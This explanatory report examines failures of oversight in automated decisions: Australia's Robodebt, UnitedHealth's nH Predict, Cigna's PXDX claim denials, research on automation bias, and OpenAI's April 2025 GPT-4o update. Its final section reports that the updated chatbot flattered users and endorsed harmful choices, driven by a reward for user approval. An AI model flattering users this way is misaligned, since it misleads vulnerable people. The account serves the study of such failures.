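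Under the old process, staff used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that it matched their real income. Robodebt made it the default for people who did not supply better evidence. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

### From legal advice to cabinet approval

Officials were warned about income averaging before they built the system. In late 2014 Human Services raised the idea with the Department of Social Services, whose lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. Given these warnings, the failure easily meets the strict test for predictability.

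In February 2015, Human Services sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The paper included Social Services' view that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February, Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation.

By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging or any legal risk, and it falsely claimed that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. Yet it planned the same 866,857 reviews of past benefits as before, with expected savings of A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped or that the legal problem had otherwise disappeared.

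Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The scheme was part of a package that was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The committee had the power to refuse, but its review was close to nominal because the proposal left out averaging. The lawyers in Social Services understood the problem but could not stop the scheme.

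The government did not obtain the opinion of the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, until September 2019. The Royal Commission also found no sign that officials had considered their legal grounds for demanding information from recipients or for adding the 10% penalty. Asking a lawyer would have cost little compared with a scheme of this size. But the answer would have required Parliament to change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission expected strong opposition to that. An honest legal review might therefore have forced the government to give up the scheme and the savings it had promised.

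### A hurried launch and three years of warnings

Human Services tested the scheme in 2015, and only about 40% of the people it contacted responded. It could therefore expect the full system to average the income of most recipients. The department never properly evaluated the trial. It released the online version to a limited group in July 2016 and to everyone in September, with known faults unresolved, and postponed testing the screens with users until 2017. It also left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

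The system soon sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files staff had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had covered. The Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase.

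Warnings then arrived from several directions.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The main welfare charities' body wrote to the minister that averaging produced inaccurate debts | Paused the online system in January 2017 to fix its operation, then resumed |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Recalculated those debts and otherwise ignored the decisions |
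| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging from tax data | Never had the draft finalised and took no action |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not establish a debt in a pending court case | Recalculated that person's debt to zero and started to seek the Solicitor-General's advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not prove a debt without further evidence | Settled a second court case and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

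Officials and ministers defended income averaging. A Social Services lawyer advised in 2017 that the government could use it "as a last resort" when someone had been given a chance to provide information and had not done so, but the advice cited no legislation or case law. The department later described averaged income as the best evidence available. The defence has some merit, because an agency that could never act without a reply would reward people for ignoring its letters. But many letters went to old addresses, and some people who did reply had their income averaged anyway.

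The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services supplied the 2017 advice but at first withheld the lawyers' warning from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the warning but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the data. The plan had always let them do so. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

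The scheme was not stopped in early 2017, even though its problems had become front-page news, and about four-fifths of its reviews took place after that. According to figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 220,439 reviews before then and 928,751 in the later phases.

### A wrong rule and a missing check

Some of the errors in Michigan and Australia needed a remedy other than human review, although both cases are often treated as lessons in keeping a human in the loop. In Kester's case, the rule was sound, but nobody checked the result against evidence the program lacked. A caseworker who opened the file could have seen that he had reported leaving his job. Averaging, however, was the wrong rule for anyone with irregular earnings, because a person who applied it correctly would still get the wrong answer.

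Robodebt is direct evidence that adding staff does not by itself fix a wrong rule. In 2015 Human Services ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still used annual tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. The department continued to average annual income throughout, even after the online system failed and it brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

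A caseworker can sometimes protect someone from a bad rule. Under the old Australian process, compliance officers could ask an employer for payslips and use the real fortnightly figures, because they had time, legal powers and permission to reject the average. A reviewer who only checks that the computer divided by 26 correctly has none of these, and may approve thousands of false debts while doing that job correctly.

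It is better to catch a wrong rule before deployment, by asking a lawyer and a benefits specialist whether it matches the law and the way people earn. In Australia, in-house lawyers had done much of this by the end of 2014. The same review could have caught Michigan's averaging, but not the unread faxes and lost mainframe records, because those faults came from the data. Someone had to test the program on real files, and caseworkers still had to examine cases once it was running, because legal review and casework are poor substitutes for each other.

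### Who answered in Australia

In 2020, the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion.

Holding individuals responsible took much longer. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate because it doubted it would find significant new evidence, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. By then a separate inquiry had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven cases were still open. According to Monash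 Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the NACC appointed a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, to reconsider its decision. It opened an investigation in April 2025.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, or tried to, by leaving out the 2014 legal advice and later giving a false account of how the scheme had changed.

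The investigators were not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead the cabinet committee. They thought it possible that colleagues had persuaded him by late February 2015 that no new law was needed. This view was more generous than that of the Royal Commission, which had dismissed the idea that anyone close to the proposal could have believed that. The investigators also accepted that the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability.

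Neither official faces a referral to prosecutors. Both made admissions during the investigation, but Australian law bars a criminal court from using that evidence against them. This protection made it easier to establish what happened, but the investigators judged that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome, saying it cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled cabinet and supported his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. The old process did use averaging, but sparingly and with other evidence. A finding that a minister was not corrupt also leaves open whether he should have asked what had happened to the change in the law that he had agreed to pursue on 20 February.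 Thompson's idea of responsibility for design applies whether or not the minister was dishonest.

In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek repeated in March 2026 that the government had accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations. On automation, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. These measures would make a bad system easier to challenge, but none requires anyone to approve the system before it goes live.

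The legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the deeper causes of harm from automated welfare decisions. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, responded to the corruption findings by calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

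The recommendations most likely to have stopped Robodebt require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, and require officials to attach any legal advice on that question when they circulate the proposal to ministers. They do not mention computers. If the second requirement had been in force on 25 March 2015, the committee would have received the lawyers' warning. The government has since changed its budget process in response to the recommendations, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

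## Health insurers' claim denials: a human signature without a human review

Unlike Michigan and Australia, which took caseworkers out of the decision, the American health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna kept doctors involved. But former employees and patients say the doctors often just approved what a computer proposed. Both companies dispute this, and no court has ruled on it.

### What nH Predict estimates

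UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. These plans cover nursing-home care after a hospital stay for as long as the patient qualifies. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, which manages this care for insurers, along with its prediction tool, nH Predict. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool for the health news site STAT in a 2023 series, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

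A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation into a program and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The program finds similar patients in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates how many days the current patient will stay. The case manager then either presses for more care or recommends that payment end. A physician reviewer at naviHealth makes the final decision.

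The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, the naviHealth client Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for over three weeks of treatment. The ruling concerned only her coverage and did not settle how much the estimate had influenced the reviewer, although naviHealth's medical director had cited it two days before the denial.

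The estimate itself also has a weakness, because it is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they cannot afford another week. A program trained on their records will treat those early departures as normal recoveries. NaviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs and could not point to a peer-reviewed one.

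### From estimate to target

Several former employees found the tool useful but complained that managers began treating its estimate as a deadline after the 2020 takeover. According to internal documents obtained by STAT, case managers had a goal of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days in 2022 and within less than 1% in 2023.

The company measured this across a case manager's whole caseload. If the program allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay 101 days in total. One patient could therefore stay much longer than predicted if others left early. This makes the target less absurd than it sounds, since a good estimate should be roughly right on average.

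A 1% margin was still very tight for one case manager. A case manager interviewed by STAT had 27 patients, and the program had estimated a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, the margin would allow about four and a half extra days in total, or about four hours per patient, and chance variation alone could exceed that. If the estimates are correct on average, individual stays typically vary by eight days either way, and a case manager handles about 580 such patients a year, then roughly three case managers in ten would exceed the 1% margin by chance, compared with about one in sixteen for the 3% margin. These chance differences would nearly cancel out across the whole company.

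A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. The spokesperson also said supervisors did not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone. Former case managers gave a different account. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said managers told her personally to stay under 3%, and later under 1%. The company dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, which she said included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines.

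One training guide told staff that if a nursing home objected, they should reply that the projection was based on a comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the guide was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the staff asking it can approve a longer stay when the answer supports one.

### What the Minnesota court has and has not decided

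Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors, and that it knew the tool was unreliable because patients won over 90% of appeals against claim denials. News reports often call this figure the tool's error rate, but it covers only people who appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the complaint puts that group at about 0.2% of patients. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, about 18 of them successful, which reveals very little about the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are probably also more likely to appeal. The figure is still a bad sign, and a company that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to check the denials that nobody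 challenged.

In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling contains no finding that a computer denied anyone care.

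UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict is not entirely consistent. The company denied any use of the tool, according to the 2025 opinion. By early 2026 its lawyers were arguing that it had not used the tool before July 2019, and that naviHealth did not use it for two other types of facility, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The main dispute is now about what the tool was for. A naviHealth spokesperson had told KFF Health News that the tool's predictions "are estimates only" and do not decide coverage. The insurer likewise insisted that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

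The 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose and approval of nH Predict, including any that show whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce performance records for the staff who make care recommendations, and its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool. It does not have to produce the source code. The board's documents may show whether anyone with the authority to reject nH Predict reviewed it, and when. The magistrate judge postponed deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions until later in the case.

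The same order cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth brought in a management company, naviHealth, along with the nH Predict tool, and either could have raised the rate.

The plaintiffs also want compensation for the price of their insurance, arguing in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for plans that promised a proper review of claims. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence against this claim, based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class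 Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations. The court had not certified the case as a class action by then, and the plaintiffs' expert evidence is due on 14 October 2026.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

Cigna uses a simpler system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which lists tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for them. When a claim pairs a test with a diagnosis that is not on its list, the program marks the claim for denial. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials in batches.

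In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The denials took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 people for the two months.

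Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial about seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said openly that it was meant to save money. Reviewing and refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests until PXDX made refusing them cheap. Muney said the list picked out only claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that having doctors read each one would make health care more expensive for little purpose.

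Cigna's figures for one test show how much the scheme depended on skipping human review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Staff predicted that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, which is roughly $135 a denial. If a proper review costs even $200, reviewing those denials would have cost more than they saved. Cigna added the test even though staff also warned in their presentation of "a negative customer experience".

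A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and asked the company's lawyers, who approved it before it went live. The account is anonymous and doesn't reveal what the lawyers were told. If it is accurate, Cigna did hold a review before deployment, and the reviewers accepted a design in which the later human check would involve almost no actual review.

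Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was created to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also pointed out that PXDX runs after treatment, so a denial affects only who pays. With nH Predict, by contrast, losing coverage can mean leaving the nursing home. Cigna is still fighting a lawsuit over PXDX, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

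### Why a reviewer stops reviewing

The two companies' doctors seem to have faced different obstacles. By the former employees' account, a Cigna doctor had thousands of claims to clear and no patient record on the screen. The claims lacked even basic details such as the patient's sex. The doctors received monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled. A doctor in those conditions can approve or refuse a batch, but has no grounds for treating one claim differently from another.

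At naviHealth, the case managers who knew the patients could not decide whether to extend their care. They spoke to patients and assembled their records, sometimes for 40 people at once, but physician reviewers made the decision. In 2021, several case managers complained that reviewers were going against their recommendations and cutting off care for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to messages seen by STAT. A senior manager said that the company knew of no such complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document. If the messages are right, at least one reviewer may have been ending patients' care without reading everything the case managers had collected.

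When a nominal review goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on whoever signed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew the idea partly from accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation that had confused them.

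Lynch's job fits this description well, because patients' relatives screamed at her over denials she had no authority to issue or withdraw. The Cigna doctors fit it less well, because they were senior professionals who could have asked for the file or declined to sign, even though others had designed the list that led to the letters bearing their names. Thompson's objection to "if I hadn't approved it, someone else would have" applies to them, even if the executives who set the pace bear more of the responsibility.

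### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Removing the targets and giving reviewers the file might still not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee automated decisions. Some forbid decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Reviewers often defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of how a program reached its answer do not reliably help. Green also worries that the promise of oversight makes people comfortable with programs that no one should use.

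The tendency to defer to automated suggestions is called automation bias, and experience reduces it but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The radiologists could see the full scan and had no quota to meet.

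Training people about AI does not solve the problem either, according to a small randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors given unaltered advice. Invented cases are a poor substitute for patients, though, and the errors were more frequent than a good model would make.

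People do sometimes catch an automated system's mistakes. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its child-welfare hotline staff a computed risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls, and nobody told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found from the county's records that staff were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had other evidence to compare with the score, and they were allowed to disagree with it.

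A person and a program together can also do better than people alone. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in this group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without significantly more false alarms.

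This result is consistent with the mammography experiment with planted errors. The Swedish trial measured how well screening worked overall with a good program, while Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists performed when the program was wrong. A hospital could gain overall from software whose mistakes its radiologists usually miss, as long as the mistakes are rare. An insurer whose program is often wrong depends on its reviewers to catch the mistakes.

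*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. A second opinion seems to be most useful when it comes from someone who knows things the program does not, such as a case manager who has met the patient. According to former staff, the insurers gave these case managers the least say.

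### The law on rubber-stamping

European data protection law distinguishes a real decision by a person from a person's signature on a computer's decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions need a specific justification, and in most cases the person affected can ask for a human to intervene.

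Under guidelines on automated decisions that EU regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot escape these duties by having an employee click "approve", because a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

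These rules are a useful test of the two systems, although they do not govern American insurers' dealings with American patients. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim without opening the file would fail the EU guidelines. NaviHealth's reviewers had the authority and, according to the company, read the records, so a European court would have to determine how strongly they drew on the estimate, and the 1% target would be relevant evidence.

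The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act lets organisations make more decisions by computer alone than the GDPR does, though it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about solely automated decisions and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Firms therefore have one less reason to fake a human check, because they can often lawfully admit that no human checked the decision, but they could still fake one to avoid the duty to inform people.

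Firms can easily overlook the difference in recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited suppliers of AI hiring software and made almost 300 recommendations in *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. A recruiter who carefully reads every application on such a tool's shortlist may sincerely believe that a person is making the decisions. A person does decide about the shortlisted candidates, but if nobody looks at the rest, the software alone has rejected them.

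### Testing the reviewers before launch

A company that plans to rely on human reviewers is assuming they will perform as needed, and it can test that assumption before deployment, like any other part of the system. The first test needs only arithmetic. Cigna could have multiplied the expected number of denials by the time it takes to read a file, then compared the result with the hours its doctors had. The calculation would have made the gap between 25,000 hours and 100 obvious.

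The second test is to plant errors. Before launching a tool like nH Predict, an insurer could mix 50 denials that independent doctors have judged wrong into several hundred sound ones and give them all to its reviewers. Reviewers who catch nine wrong denials in ten should find about 45, and those who catch half should find about 25, so even 50 planted errors would be enough to distinguish them. The insurer should also count how many sound denials the reviewers overturn, since a reviewer who overturned every denial would catch all the wrong ones.

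During the trial, the reviewers need the same caseloads, screens and performance targets they will have after launch. Giving doctors 20 minutes per file reveals little about how they will perform with two. People also concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them, and become less alert when errors are rare. That is why airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine during ordinary shifts. An insurer could likewise keep planting errors after launch, withdrawing them before any patient receives a letter.

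Someone has to decide beforehand what score the reviewers must reach and who can stop the launch if they fall short. Green would require government agencies to prove that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. If the reviewers fail the test, the organisation can hire more of them, give them better information or drop the target that discourages them from disagreeing with the program. If none of these works, the program has to be accurate enough to run without reviewers, and the organisation should stop telling customers that a doctor decides.

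## Chatbot releases at OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI: warnings overruled and reviews skipped

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. It withdrew the update within days. Unlike the insurers' doctors, OpenAI's testers had spent a lot of time with the system, and some sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial seemed to like it. The fullest record is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good report on a system outage.

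### How a reward for pleasing users changed GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one of the AI models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The finished model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

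The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Such ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer might score 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, and a flattering one 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores 7.2 and the flattering one 5.8. If quality and approval count equally, the flattering answer scores 7 and the frank one 6, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

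The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to produce answers that please the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interests.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes some of the many examples that users posted. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are users' own reports, but OpenAI agreed that the update could reinforce negative emotions and urge impulsive actions, and that this raised mental health concerns.

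### What each check found

OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
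| Hands-on testing | How the model behaved in conversation with OpenAI's own experts | Some experts said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | How a small number of real users rated and used the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered dangers that came from the user, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but a sycophantic model can harm a person who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts), but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

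An A/B test gives some users the new version of a product and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a flattering model would do well because it was flattering. The good result suggested that the training had worked, but it was poor evidence that the new behaviour benefited anyone.

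The remaining check was by experts who talked to the model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

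### The decision to launch

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite its good results. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

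In its account, the company says only that "we" made the decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and what the approval process had been. The testers could give advice but could not block the launch, which someone else had the authority to approve. A collective admission of error is better than a denial, but it leaves Thompson's problem of many hands unsolved because it doesn't identify who was responsible.

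"It felt slightly off" is too vague to have made the failure strictly predictable, but other evidence from before the launch was much more specific. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Georgetown Law also cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The study found that preference models, which predict what answers people will like, often favour a convincing sycophantic answer over an accurate one. A reviewer who knew of that result, and saw that OpenAI had added a reward for user approval, would have known to test whether the reward made the model more sycophantic.

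Georgetown Law links the failure to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff over the previous year and to a press report that the company had reduced the time it spent on safety testing. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on AI safety, later testified that she had seen the company focus less on research and more on products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). These pressures may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The reviewers had time for several kinds of test, but these did not include the one they needed.

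### When a vague warning should stop a release

There is a reasonable case for what OpenAI did. Expert testers know the old version well, so any change of personality may feel wrong to them at first. Their taste in tone may also differ from that of most users. If one vague objection can block a release, a company with dozens of testers will release very little, and the testers may learn to keep their doubts to themselves. A chatbot update is also easier to reverse than a change to a benefits system, and OpenAI restored the old version within about five days. OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they objected to every second update, their unease was little evidence of a problem.

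The case for holding the release depends on whether the favourable tests could have found the fault. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to about 14%. Suppose also that 90% of sound updates do well in the A/B test. If the test is good at detecting such faults and only 20% of faulty updates do well, a good result lowers the chance to about 3%. If the test cannot detect them, 90% of faulty updates will also do well, and the chance stays at about 14%.

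OpenAI relied on its A/B test, which could not detect sycophancy. The result may even have favored the sycophantic model, because flattery tends to raise ratings.

Whether a 14% chance of a serious fault justifies a delay depends on how much harm the delay would do. If a delay would uncover the fault half the time, it is worthwhile when a bad release would do at least 15 times as much harm as the delay. That seems likely here. Most people lose little by waiting another week for a chatbot with a slightly better personality. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's estimate, and some of them were asking it for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old version prevents further harm but cannot undo the harm to people who have already followed bad advice.

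OpenAI could also have measured the problem its testers sensed. Staff might have asked them for the conversations that bothered them, noticed the agreeable answers, and written 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan or a false belief. They could then have given these messages to the old and new versions and counted how often each agreed. If the old version endorsed 20 of the bad ideas and the new one 60, the difference would be about five times the standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, so OpenAI would not have had to write every question itself. The work might have taken a few people a few days.

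This approach works less well when a warning is vague, because staff must guess what it is about before they can test for it. Testers who dislike a model's tone might be reacting to flattery, long-windedness or too many exclamation marks. But asking them for examples takes little effort, and in this case would probably have made the problem clear.

A vague warning is therefore enough reason to delay a release when the favourable results come from tests that could not have detected the problem. The delay should last as long as it takes to run a test that could detect it. If the new test finds nothing and the testers still cannot explain their unease, the case for launching becomes much stronger.

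### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised that faults such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality would block a launch until someone resolved them. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. That commitment could have reversed the April decision, but it does not specify who decides whether a tester's unease is serious enough to block a launch.

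The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a new version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, since people who know that a chatbot has just been updated are more likely to notice differences in its answers.

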